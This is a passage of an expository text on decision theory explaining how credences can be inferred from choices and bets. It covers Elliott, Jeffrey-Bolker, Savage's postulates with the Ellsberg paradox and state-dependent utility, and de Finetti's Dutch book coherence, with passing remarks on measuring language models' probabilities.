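Elliott's solution is to use only bets whose prizes settle whether P is true, and to change the swap to work with them. The two bets can contain different prizes, as long as each prize in one is as good as its counterpart in the other.

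Take the football fan who values a party at 12 after a win and 8 after a defeat, and an evening at home at 0 either way. The ordinary swap makes this fan look undecided about the match when their credence in a win is really 0.4. To correct this, the observer looks for something that is as good after a defeat as the party is after a win. Suppose the fan would value a party with a free dinner after a defeat at 12. The observer then offers these bets:

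- the party after a win, an evening at home after a defeat
- an evening at home after a win, the party with dinner after a defeat

If p is the fan's credence in a win, the bets are worth 12p and 12(1 − p), which are equal only when p is 0.5. The fan still cares about the result, but the observer has chosen prizes that compensate for that.

Elliott uses the same idea to compare gaps in utility. The observer can replace any outcome with an equally good one and use different fifty-fifty propositions in the two bets.

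Elliott's version has nine axioms. Most of them resemble Ramsey's. For example, preferences must be transitive, comparisons of gaps must be transitive, and every bet must have a sure outcome that is exactly as good. The main additions are:

- The only bets are possible ones. The prize for P being true must include P, and the other prize must include its falsity.
- For any two outcomes, there is a fifty-fifty proposition P, an outcome as good as the first in which P is true, and an outcome as good as the second in which P is false.
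- A bet is never better than its better prize or worse than its worse one.

The second of these takes the place of Ramsey's first axiom. To make it plausible, Elliott imagines a world much like ours in which someone far away once tossed a fair coin. It landed heads, nobody paid attention, and nothing came of it. Most people would find a world in which it landed tails just as good. The axiom requires only a suitable pair of worlds at each level of value, so coin tosses can be important in other worlds. Some worlds may have no equal in value, but Elliott expects this to be rare and thinks it would leave a few utilities unmeasured without affecting the rest.

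Elliott proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy the nine axioms has a scale of utility on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The observer can then calculate credences as Ramsey did. This gives a single answer only with a further condition, which Ramsey had also assumed: the answer must be the same for all prizes. Exactly one set of credences then fits the person's preferences. These credences need not obey the laws of probability, though more conditions can bring them closer. Each row of this table keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

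| Condition | What it guarantees | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A credence comes out the same for all prizes | Every credence is unique and lies between 0 and 1 | A credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain |
| "A if P, B if not" is as good as "B if not-P, A if P" | Credences in P and not-P add up to 1 | A credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.5 in rain with wind |
| If P implies Q, a bet on P is never better than an equivalent bet on Q | The credence in P is no higher than the credence in Q | A credence of 0.2 in each of three horses, one of which must win |

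Elliott found it difficult to rule out cases like the horses without assuming that credences add up or bringing in bets with more than two prizes. Elliott still sees this flexibility as an advantage, since ordinary people's credences probably break the laws of probability. But Ramsey wanted to show that credences obey those laws, and these theorems don't show that.

These ways of avoiding neutrality have other drawbacks too. The outcomes are whole possible worlds, which nobody can imagine in full detail, and there must be infinitely many of them. The chooser also has to recognize whenever two descriptions are logically equivalent. And the observer has to find out that a defeat with a party and dinner is exactly as good for the fan as a win with a party. Nobody can give the fan a win, so the observer has to ask the fan. The Stanford experimenters, by contrast, could play their bets for real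 money. Avoiding neutrality therefore makes the method depend more on what people say about hypothetical choices.

### What happens when the axioms fail slightly

Elliott's short book *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024) gives a version of the theorem for a finite number of propositions and outcomes. It again uses prizes that settle whether P is true and again yields a single credence in each proposition.

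The book also considers people who don't quite satisfy the axioms. Suppose Dora, whose utility is the square root of her total dollars, is offered a bet that pays $100 if it rains and $0 otherwise. The observer can't find a sum that she thinks is exactly as good as the bet, but she prefers the bet to $49 and prefers $64 to the bet. Her credence in rain must then lie between 0.7 and 0.8, because $49, $64 and $100 have utilities of 7, 8 and 10.

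A range can also describe someone whose credence seems to change with the prizes. The Stanford student's three ranges had no value in common, but the narrowest interval that touches all of them runs only from 0.35 to 0.41. Elliott argues, against critics, that we can learn something about a person's credence without finding a unique value for it.

The method does, however, need the agent to strictly prefer some outcomes to others. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk may be confident that it will rain, but finds every bet on rain as good as every other. Elliott answers that the monk's credence is a state that would typically affect choices if the monk came to care about something. This explains how the monk can have credences, but gives an observer no way to measure them.

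### Ranking news instead of bets

All these versions still use bets whose prizes nobody can deliver. Jeffrey's objection therefore still applies unless people can choose as if the bets were available, as Bradley proposed. Elliott adds that people may also have to be told to leave their other credences unchanged while they imagine the choice. It is uncertain how well anyone can do this.

Jeffrey preferred to remove the bets altogether. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, a person ranks propositions by how welcome the news of each would be. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends, during which the swimmer might get cramp. The value of the news is an average of the swim with cramp and the swim without it, weighted by how likely the swimmer thinks each is. In general,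 if A and B can't both be true,

u(A or B) = (p(A) × u(A) + p(B) × u(B)) / (p(A) + p(B)).

This gives Jeffrey and Bolker their own test for equal credences, which requires neither a neutral proposition nor a bet. Suppose A and B are equally welcome, C is more welcome, and no two of them can be true together. If the chooser is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B are equally probable for that person. For example, suppose A and B each have a utility of 4, C has a utility of 10, and the credences in A and C are both 0.2. "A or C" is then worth 7. "B or C" is also worth 7 if the credence in B is 0.2, but it is worth 8 if that credence is 0.1.

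But a complete ranking of this kind usually fits more than one set of credences. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and consider two descriptions of Dora. In the first, her credences are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and her utilities are 2, 0 and −2. In the second, her credences are 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, and her utilities are 4, 0 and −12. Both descriptions rank every piece of news in the same order:

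| News | Utility in the first description | Utility in the second description |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 2 | 4 |
| Sun or cloud | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Cloud | 0 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | −0.67 | −2.4 |
| Rain | −2 | −12 |

In the second description Dora thinks rain half as likely as in the first, but dislikes it much more. Asking her more detailed questions about the weather need not help us choose between the descriptions. To get from the first to the second, we multiply her credence in each proposition by 1 + u/4, where u is its utility, and change the utility to 3u / (1 + u/4). This preserves her preference order over all propositions, however finely we divide them, as long as every utility is above −4.

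A single bet on a fair coin would distinguish the two descriptions. Dora would choose between a cloudy day for certain and a day that will be sunny if the coin lands heads and rainy if it lands tails. Under the first description she is indifferent, because the bet is worth (2 − 2) / 2 = 0. Under the second she prefers the cloudy day, because the bet is worth (4 − 12) / 2 = −4. Jeffrey can't use this comparison, because Dora knows that a coin doesn't control the weather. Broome notes that Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. But this also means that the theory can't determine a unique credence.

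The theory does identify a unique set of credences if utility has no limit in either direction, since any such conversion would then make some credences negative. But Broome finds it unclear what would make someone's preferences unlimited in this way, and calls Jeffrey's own condition for it opaque. Bradley (2006) instead brings back conditional prospects in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, with a theorem about preferences over both ordinary and conditional propositions.

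A ranking of news can also differ from the choices a person would make. In an example that Broome discusses, Dora and her twin each decide separately whether to be nice or nasty. Dora gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of them is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets 0. The twins think alike, so suppose Dora has a credence of 0.9 that they will do the same thing. The news that she will be nice is then worth 4.5 to her, and the news that she will be nasty is worth 1.6. But her decision has no effect on her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets more by being nasty. Most people think she should therefore be nasty if she cares only about herself. An observer who inferred her ranking of the news from that choice would get it backwards.

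### Neutral enough for the prizes on offer

For an actual experiment, it may be enough to find a proposition that is neutral with respect to the prizes in use. Sobel suggested weakening Ramsey's first axiom to require only that, for any four outcomes, there is a fifty-fifty proposition that is neutral with respect to those four. Comparing two gaps in value involves only four outcomes. Elliott points out that Sobel's definition still relied on atomic propositions, and thinks it simpler to avoid neutrality entirely. But an experimenter can choose a few prizes first and then look for an event that doesn't affect their value. It then doesn't matter that the event would affect a bet on Dan Quayle's hair or a choice between $100,000 and a kick.

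The event also doesn't have to be perfectly neutral. If the gap in utility between two prizes is 5% larger when P is true than when it is false, a chooser is indifferent to swapping them at a credence of 1 / 2.05, or about 0.488. If the gap is 1% larger, the credence is about 0.498. The Stanford experimenters could place a student's credence only between about 0.48 and 0.52, so they would not have noticed either departure from 1/2.

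## How does Savage get a probability from choices, and what must he assume about value?

Ramsey used a neutral event to measure utility, and then used utility to measure credence. Leonard Savage found a way to compare credences without measuring utility first. Suppose someone can choose which of two events will win them a prize. If the prize is worth the same to them whichever event occurs, their choice shows which event they think more probable. Savage therefore didn't need a special proposition like the dust storm on Mars, but he had to assume that no event affects what a prize is worth, which is roughly what Ramsey assumed about a single event.

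### States, acts and consequences

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A *state* is a way the world might be, described fully enough to settle everything relevant to the decision. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is an option that has a consequence in each state. In Savage's example, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and you must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten.

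| Act | Consequence if the egg is good | Consequence if the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If you aren't sure whether one rotten egg would ruin the omelet, you need four states instead of two, to cover both possibilities. A plan such as "break it into the bowl, and take the family to a restaurant if that goes wrong" counts as a single act. Savage also counted every other way of assigning a consequence to each state as an act, including ones that nobody could carry out, such as getting an unspoiled six-egg omelet even if the egg is rotten.

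### The seven postulates

Savage's postulates, which he numbered P1 to P7, are conditions on a person's preferences between acts. In plain words:

1. The person can rank all acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive. Someone who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer must prefer a swim to a beer.
2. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what that consequence is. If Dora prefers "tea if it rains, $10 if not" to "coffee if it rains, $10 if not", she must still prefer the tea when both offers pay $50 in dry weather.
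3. Learning that an event has occurred does not change how the person ranks consequences, unless they regarded the event as practically impossible. If Dora prefers $100 to $50, she still does when she hears that it is raining.
4. The event on which a person would rather stake a prize does not depend on the prize. If Dora would rather stake $1 on rain than on a home win, she would also rather stake $100 on rain.
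5. The person prefers at least one consequence to another. The Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes breaks this postulate.
6. If the person prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's consequence in any one of them would not affect the preference. If Dora prefers $100 to $90, she still does when the offer of $100 has a clause that leaves her with nothing if a coin lands heads twenty times in a row.
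7. If the person likes every possible consequence of one act at least as much as a second act, they do not prefer the second act. If Dora likes every prize in a raffle at least as much as an evening at the cinema, she does not prefer the cinema to a ticket for the raffle.

The seventh postulate is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Peter Fishburn later found that the postulates together imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit, which surprised Savage.

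Savage offered the postulates mainly as a standard for policing his own decisions, and he called them "crude and shallow" as a description of how people behave. But an observer who wants to measure people's credences also needs the postulates to describe their behavior roughly. This is hard to establish because the postulates cover every conceivable pair of acts. Andrews (2026) also notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions, such as the sixth postulate, have no content for a finite set of choices.

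### The sure-thing principle

The second postulate comes from an idea Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. Apart from the requirement that people can rank their options, Savage knew of no other principle of decision that people accept so readily. Savage didn't use the principle as a postulate in this form because it refers to what the businessman knows, and the theory doesn't define knowledge. The second postulate expresses the idea using only preferences between acts.

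Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies it. If p is Dora's credence in rain, she compares

p × u(tea) + (1 − p) × u($10) with p × u(coffee) + (1 − p) × u($10)

and the terms for dry weather cancel, however much money she would get. An observer can therefore ignore the states in which two acts agree, and can say which act Dora prefers *given* rain.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described a choice in which many people break this postulate. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you can choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D:

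| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, which violates the second postulate. A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and changing that payoff to $100 in both turns A into C and B into D. Under the postulate, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D.

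No credences fit the common pattern, because preferring A to B implies a higher credence in red than in black, and preferring D to C implies the opposite. The contradiction remains even if the colour of the ball affects how much the money is worth. If winning $100 is worth r after a red ball and b after a black one, the first choice implies that p(red) × r is greater than p(black) × b, and the second implies that it is smaller.

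People who choose A and D can sensibly say that they know A wins with a chance of 1/3 and D with a chance of 2/3, whereas the chance for B could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and for C anything from 1/3 to 1. Economists call this preference for known chances *ambiguity aversion*. Andrews, who notes that language models show it too, thinks some people might want it in a system that faces real uncertainty. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for a chooser who considers a range of credences and judges each act by whichever is worst for that act. If this chooser considers every possible mix of black and yellow balls, the worst chances for A, B, C and D are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the chooser picks A and D.

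Savage responded to people who broke his postulates by comparing their reactions with his own. When he found that his own preferences ran in a circle, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he always found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. But Ellsberg reported that some people who had felt committed to the postulates, including Savage, still wanted to keep the choices that broke them after thinking the urn over. *On rereading Savage* (2021) treats the urn as a way to see what the postulates imply, not as a reason to reject them. This is a reasonable attitude to the postulates as ideals, but an observer still can't assign a single credence in black to someone who picks A and D.

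Decision theorists accepted the theory despite such objections. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox and the debate on subjective probabilities*, they did so quickly enough that Savage didn't have to defend it and could spend most of his time on statistics, where his ideas met more resistance.

### From "more probable than" to a number

Savage imagined someone holding two eggs, one brown and one white. To find out which egg the person thinks is more likely to be good, we ask them to choose one and offer them a dollar if it is good. If they choose the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. Without this promise, the person's breakfast would depend on whether the eggs were good, and the value of the dollar to them might too.

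The size of the prize doesn't matter, for the same reason as in Ramsey's prize swap. If A is the prize and B is what the person gets otherwise, staking A on event E rather than on event F changes the expected utility by

(p(E) − p(F)) × (u(A) − u(B)).

As long as A is better than B, this is positive exactly when E is more probable than F. The swap is the case where F is the negation of E.

Under Savage's fourth postulate, which of two events a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. Savage admitted that a person might choose differently for a penny than for a dollar, because a penny isn't worth much thought. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

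The postulates give the resulting order of events the properties we would expect of "more probable than". It is transitive, and no event is less probable than an impossible one. The order of two events also stays the same if we add to both a third event that can't occur with either. Suppose the weather at noon will be exactly one of rain, snow, fog or sunshine. If Dora would rather stake $100 on rain than on snow, she would rather stake it on "rain or fog" than on "snow or fog". This follows from the second postulate, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if there is fog. People who choose A and D from Ellsberg's urn break this rule.

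The same order can fit more than one set of probabilities. If Dora thinks sunshine more probable than cloud, cloud more probable than rain, and "cloud or rain" more probable than sunshine, her credences could be 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, or 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some orders of finitely many events satisfy all the rules above but don't fit any probabilities.

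We can get numbers by comparing rain with coin tosses. Four tosses can produce 16 sequences of heads and tails. Suppose Dora doesn't mind which sequence carries a prize. She thinks them equally probable, so her credence in each is 1/16. Next we ask whether she would rather stake $100 on rain or on a set of sequences, any of which would win. If she prefers rain to 11 sequences but not to 12, her credence in rain is above 11/16, or 0.6875, and no higher than 12/16, or 0.75.

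With ten tosses there are 1,024 sequences. If Dora's credence is 0.72, she will prefer a bet on rain to a bet on 737 of them, but not to a bet on 738, which puts her credence between about 0.7197 and 0.7207. Each further toss halves this range, so only one number can fit all her choices.

De Finetti had assumed that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. Savage thought this too convenient, and considered a perfectly fair coin "a considerable idealization". His sixth postulate is logically stronger, but he found it easier to accept because the coin doesn't have to be fair. Suppose Dora thinks rain less probable than a home win. With enough tosses of the coin, each sequence of heads and tails becomes so improbable that she still thinks "rain or this sequence" less probable than a home win.

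Savage proved that this is enough to divide the states into n events that are nearly equally probable, meaning that no group of them is more probable than any group with one more member. If k is the largest number of these events that can together be no more probable than rain, the credence in rain lies between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. The gap between these limits shrinks to zero as n grows.

The sixth postulate also excludes infinitely good or bad consequences, because even the worst consequence must stop mattering when it is improbable enough. Pascal thought salvation was infinitely good, and people sometimes speak of death as infinitely bad. Savage replied that nobody who would risk crossing a street to greet a friend really thinks death is infinitely bad.

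In practice, an observer can't get all these comparisons by offering real prizes one after another. Savage's example is a hot man who can have a swim, a shower or a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, a choice between the shower and the beer shows only which he would rather add to a swim. Savage's colleague W. Allen Wallis suggested asking the man to rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him the one he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank all three honestly.

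### Utility comes second

Once Savage has the credences, he can measure utility much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, with credences in place of their known probabilities. If Dora is indifferent between $25 for certain and a bet that pays $100 on 8 of the 16 sequences and nothing on the rest, $25 has a utility halfway between those of $0 and $100. Ramsey's observer got the same result with a neutral event.

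Savage's postulates require infinitely many states but only two consequences, whereas Ramsey's axioms require infinitely many levels of utility. Someone who could receive only $0 or $100 could therefore satisfy all of Savage's postulates but not Ramsey's axioms.

### A prize that stays the same in every state

When Dora compares a prize on rain with a prize on 11 sequences, she can collect the first only if it rains but may collect the second in any weather. The comparison reveals her credence only if $100 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. Savage's third postulate is meant to ensure this.

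Savage's own example seems at first to violate this assumption. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the bathing suit. If they learned that the picnic would not be near water, they would prefer the racket. Savage answered that the consequences are experiences, such as "a refreshing swim with friends" or sitting on a hot beach with a useless racket, and not owning a bathing suit. Learning where the picnic is doesn't change how the person ranks those experiences.

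But the third postulate concerns only how a person ranks consequences, and the ranking can stay the same while the differences in utility change. Suppose Emil sells ice cream and earns nothing on rainy days, so money matters more to him then. Each dollar he wins, up to $100, gives him 2 units of utility if it rains and 1 unit if it stays dry. His credence in rain is 0.5.

Emil satisfies all seven postulates. He prefers more money to less in any weather, and the event on which he would rather stake a prize never depends on its size. A prize of $100 on rain is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 to him. The same prize on k of the 16 sequences, which he could collect in either kind of weather, is worth

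(k/16) × (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100) = (k/16) × 150.

This is 93.75 for 10 sequences and about 103 for 11. Emil therefore prefers a bet on rain to a bet on 10 sequences, but not to a bet on 11. As the number of tosses grows, the proportion of sequences at which his preference switches approaches 100/150, so Savage's observer assigns him a credence of 2/3 in rain.

This works for any number of states. We can multiply the utilities in each state s by a positive number c(s), as long as we divide the credence in that state by the same number and then rescale the credences so that they add up to 1:

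new credence in s = (p(s) / c(s)) / (the sum of p(t) / c(t) over all states t).

An act's expected utility is a sum of credences multiplied by utilities. The change multiplies every term in that sum by the same amount, so it never alters a choice. In Emil's case we halve the utilities for rain and leave those for dry weather alone. His credences of 0.5 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.5, and then 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. Many other descriptions fit his choices just as well:

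| Credence in rain | Utility of a dollar if it rains | Utility of a dollar if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 2 |

Savage's theorem singles out the third row because only that row has a *state-independent utility*, meaning that a consequence is worth the same in every state. The postulates guarantee that such a description exists, but not that it is the true one.

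Even if we assume that prizes are equally valuable in every state, we can reach two different probabilities for the same person. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this in 1990 with an example involving two currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy 100 yen if it rains and 200 yen if it stays dry. Suppose Dora is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in any weather assigns her a credence of 1/2 in rain. If the prize is 200 yen instead, she would rather win it if it rains, because it would then be worth two dollars instead of one. An observer who assumes that a yen is worth the same in any weather therefore assigns her a credence of 2/3 in rain. Both sets of choices satisfy Savage's postulates.

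### Savage's small worlds

Savage had come close to this problem. He admitted that ordinary prizes are not final consequences. A convertible, for example, is worth more to its buyer if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and less if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. A complete analysis would have to cover the rest of the buyer's life, which nobody can do, so people work with simplified problems that Savage called *small worlds*.

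He then showed that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probability. The probability that the observer infers for an event is

the true probability × (the average gap in value between two prizes if the event occurs) / (the average gap overall).

In Emil's case, the gap between $100 and nothing is 200 if it rains and 150 on average, so the formula gives 0.5 × 200/150, or 2/3. Savage felt the chance of being misled this way was "remote", but he couldn't find a practical test for it and called this "ground for caution".

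He thought it safe to assume that the numbers drawn in a lottery don't affect what a car or $1,000 is worth to an ordinary person, unless that person holds a ticket. Propositions about the draw are therefore very similar to Ramsey's neutral propositions. Emil's coin is neutral in the same way, so the observer gets Emil's credences in the coin sequences right. The observer goes wrong when comparing the sequences with rain, which is not neutral for Emil.

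### Mr. Smith's wife

The mathematician Robert Aumann pressed the problem in a letter to Savage, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), using the example of a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out four versions of the case. He supposes that the husband, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife wants his opinion of her chances. An observer tries to infer that opinion from his bets.

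In every version, winning x dollars has a utility of x for Mr. Smith if she survives. The versions differ in how he would take her death:

| How he would take her death | Utility of x dollars if she dies | What the observer finds |
|---|---|---|
| He would become cautious | √x | He breaks the fourth postulate |
| He would give up worldly goods | −x | He breaks the third postulate |
| He would enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | He breaks no postulate, and seems to have a credence of 2/3 in her survival |
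| He would stop caring about anything | The same for every x | He breaks no postulate, and seems certain that she will survive |

In the last two versions his actual credence in her survival is 0.5.

The cautious husband's choice between two bets can reverse when the prize changes, which shows an observer that something is wrong. Suppose his credence in his wife's death is 0.5, and he can stake a prize either on her death or on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can occur only if she survives. A $100 prize is worth 10 to him if she dies and 100 if she survives, so he compares 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.1 × 100 = 10 and bets on the less probable event. A $9 prize is worth 3 if she dies and 9 if she survives, so he compares 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and bets on her death. In the last two versions, changing the prize does not reveal the problem.

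Baccelli concludes that even when someone satisfies every postulate, we can safely infer only that they give a credence above zero to any event in which it matters to them what they would receive. We cannot infer with certainty which of two such events they think more probable.

### Savage's reply and the constant acts

Savage answered Aumann much as he had answered the bathing suit example. The consequence is "$100, and my wife has died" rather than just "$100", and it differs from "$100, and my wife is well". Described this way, each consequence can have a single utility.

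Savage's method then requires impossible acts. He defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between two *constant acts*, each of which gives one of the consequences in every state. A constant act that gives "$100, and my wife is well" has to give it even in the state in which she dies. Savage wrote back that he could imagine that the lady dies medically and yet returns to her husband in good health.

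If every consequence specifies the state, most acts become impossible. An act is then possible only if it assigns each state a consequence that specifies that state, which is true of one act in four with two states and one in 256 with four. Ramsey's method avoids impossible acts because the prizes in his swap don't specify whether the proposition is true.

Baccelli also objects that redescribing the consequences rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Yet insurance economists commonly assume that money is worth more or less to people depending on their health, and this assumption is easy to understand.

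Whether 2/3 is the wrong answer for Emil depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views. The first treats a credence as a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. The second, which they associate with Savage and microeconomics, treats it as a formal construct that we derive from a person's preferences. A defender of the second view can say that 2/3 belongs to a simple and accurate summary of Emil's choices, and that no bet on the weather will ever prove it wrong. This may be enough for predicting what Emil will do, but it is not enough for Mrs. Smith, who has to decide whether to have the operation. If her husband thinks her chances are even, an observer who tells her that he puts them at two in three has misled her.

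### Asking about more than bets

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a remedy, which Baccelli defends. The observer asks a person to rank imaginary lotteries with a given chance for each state and each prize. Since the person doesn't have to use their own credences, their answers show how much the prizes are worth to them in each state.

Suppose the observer asks Emil to imagine that rain has a chance of exactly 1/3 and to compare "$100 if it rains, nothing if it stays dry" with "nothing if it rains, $100 if it stays dry". The first is worth 1/3 × 200 to him and the second 2/3 × 100, so he is indifferent. The observer can infer that money is worth twice as much to Emil in the rain. Emil's real bets show that credence multiplied by utility is also twice as large for rain as for dry weather. Dividing this ratio by the ratio of utilities gives equal credences in rain and dry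 weather, so his credence in rain is 0.5.

This works only if Emil can set aside his own opinion about the weather and reason from the stated chance. It also assumes that he values money in the imaginary lotteries as he does in his real choices. Karni and Schmeidler can partly check this, because one of their postulates requires a person to rank the prizes within each state the same way in both settings. Their full theorem also compares lotteries that give rain different chances. Baccelli points out that nobody faces such a choice, since people act on one set of beliefs at a time. He accepts this drawback and argues that any complete solution to the problem has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

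Ramsey's method would also assign Emil a credence of 0.5, because its prizes can include the weather. But it would require him to compare "$100 and rain" with "$100 and no rain", and nobody can offer him that choice either.

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze developed another theory, for people who can influence the events they bet on. For example, an archer who stands to win $100 by missing a target has a reason to miss it. His theory doesn't help with Mr. Smith, who has no influence on the operation.

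In Karni and Schmeidler's imaginary lotteries, the husband who would stop caring about anything if his wife died is indifferent to money he would receive after her death, even when the stated chance of her death is high. The observer can therefore tell that he ignores bets on her death out of grief and not because he is sure she will live, but still cannot find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

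## Do small stakes, or prizes paid in lottery tickets, take utility out of a bet?

Bruno de Finetti's method is much easier to use than Ramsey's or Savage's. He asked people to price bets in money, and assumed that twice as much money is worth twice as much to them if the sums are small. He tried this on his students, who had to price bets on Italian football matches. Gillies reports in *The subjective theory* that de Finetti invited the porter to take part too, and that the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

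### One price for buying and selling

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. If Dora would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 70 cents, her probability for rain is 0.7. The *stake* is the sum the ticket pays if the event occurs. At a price of q per dollar of stake, a ticket with a stake of S costs q × S.

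Dora has to name her price before she knows whether she will buy or sell the bet. If she knew she would be buying, she would name a low price, and if selling, a high one. Gillies compares this to asking a share dealer what a share is worth without revealing whether you want to buy or sell.

### Prices that guarantee a loss

De Finetti called a set of prices *coherent* if no opponent can combine tickets so that whoever named the prices is certain to lose. He proved that prices are coherent exactly when they satisfy the laws of probability.

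Suppose Dora prices tickets on a football match at 0.5 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.3 for an away win. Because these prices add up to 1.1, an opponent can sell her a $100 ticket on each result for a total of $50 + $30 + $30 = $110. Exactly one ticket will pay $100, so she loses $10 however the match ends. If she had priced the draw at 0.1, the prices would have added up to 0.9. The opponent could have bought all three tickets from her for $90, and she would have had to pay out $100. If the prices add up to 1, neither trade makes her lose money.

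A similar argument covers the probability of one event given another. Dora can price a ticket on the home team winning the league that is cancelled, with her money returned, if the team doesn't win tomorrow. Suppose her price for this ticket is 0.6, her price for a win tomorrow is 0.5, and her price for the team winning both is 0.4. By the laws of probability the last price should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Her opponent sells her a $100 ticket on both, and buys from her a $100 conditional ticket and a $60 ticket on tomorrow's match. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

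| What the team does | Ticket on both, bought for $40 | Conditional ticket, sold for $60 | Ticket on tomorrow, sold for $30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins tomorrow and wins the league | +60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Wins tomorrow but not the league | −40 | +60 | −30 | −10 |
| Does not win tomorrow | −40 | 0 | +30 | −10 |

If her prices obey the laws of probability, no combination of tickets traded at those prices can lose her money in every outcome. We can show this by multiplying her gain in each possible outcome by her price for that outcome and adding up the results. Because her prices obey the laws, the sum is zero for any ticket she trades at her price, so it is also zero for any combination of tickets. If she lost money in every outcome, the sum would be negative.

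The size of the guaranteed loss measures how incoherent the prices are. Andrews proposes using this measure to score the probabilities that language models report, with total stakes limited to $1. Under that limit, an opponent could take a guaranteed 3.3 cents from Dora at her prices for the football match.

This theorem is about prices, so it applies to credences only if people's prices match their credences. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses a recent objection to that assumption. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If they buy a $1 ticket on rain at a price of x, their expected gain is 0.6 × (1 − x) − 0.6 × x, which is zero when x is 0.5. They would price a ticket on no rain at 0.5 too. These prices are coherent, although the credences add up to 1.2. One of Pettigrew's replies is to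 permit the person to pay the price that matches the credence as well. If they paid 0.6 for each ticket, they would be sure to lose money, which may show that something is wrong with their credences. But an observer who saw only the two prices of 0.5 would not notice the problem.

### Where the value of money comes in

Suppose a person has W dollars and a credence of p in the event, and is indifferent to buying a ticket with stake S at a price of q. A ticket that wins brings in (1 − q)S after its cost, and a ticket that loses costs qS. Indifference therefore means that

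p × [u(W + (1 − q)S) − u(W)] = (1 − p) × [u(W) − u(W − qS)].

If every dollar is worth the same, the brackets are proportional to (1 − q)S and qS. The equation then reduces to p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so the price equals the credence. The price usually differs from the credence if dollars differ in value.

Dora has $100, her utility is the square root of her total wealth in dollars, and her credence that a coin will land heads is 0.5. She would pay at most $43.75 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. At that price she would end up with either $156.25 or $56.25, and the utilities of those amounts, 12.5 and 7.5, average 10, which is her utility without the ticket. But she would not sell such a ticket for less than $56.25. She therefore has no single price at which she would both buy and sell, as de Finetti's definition requires.

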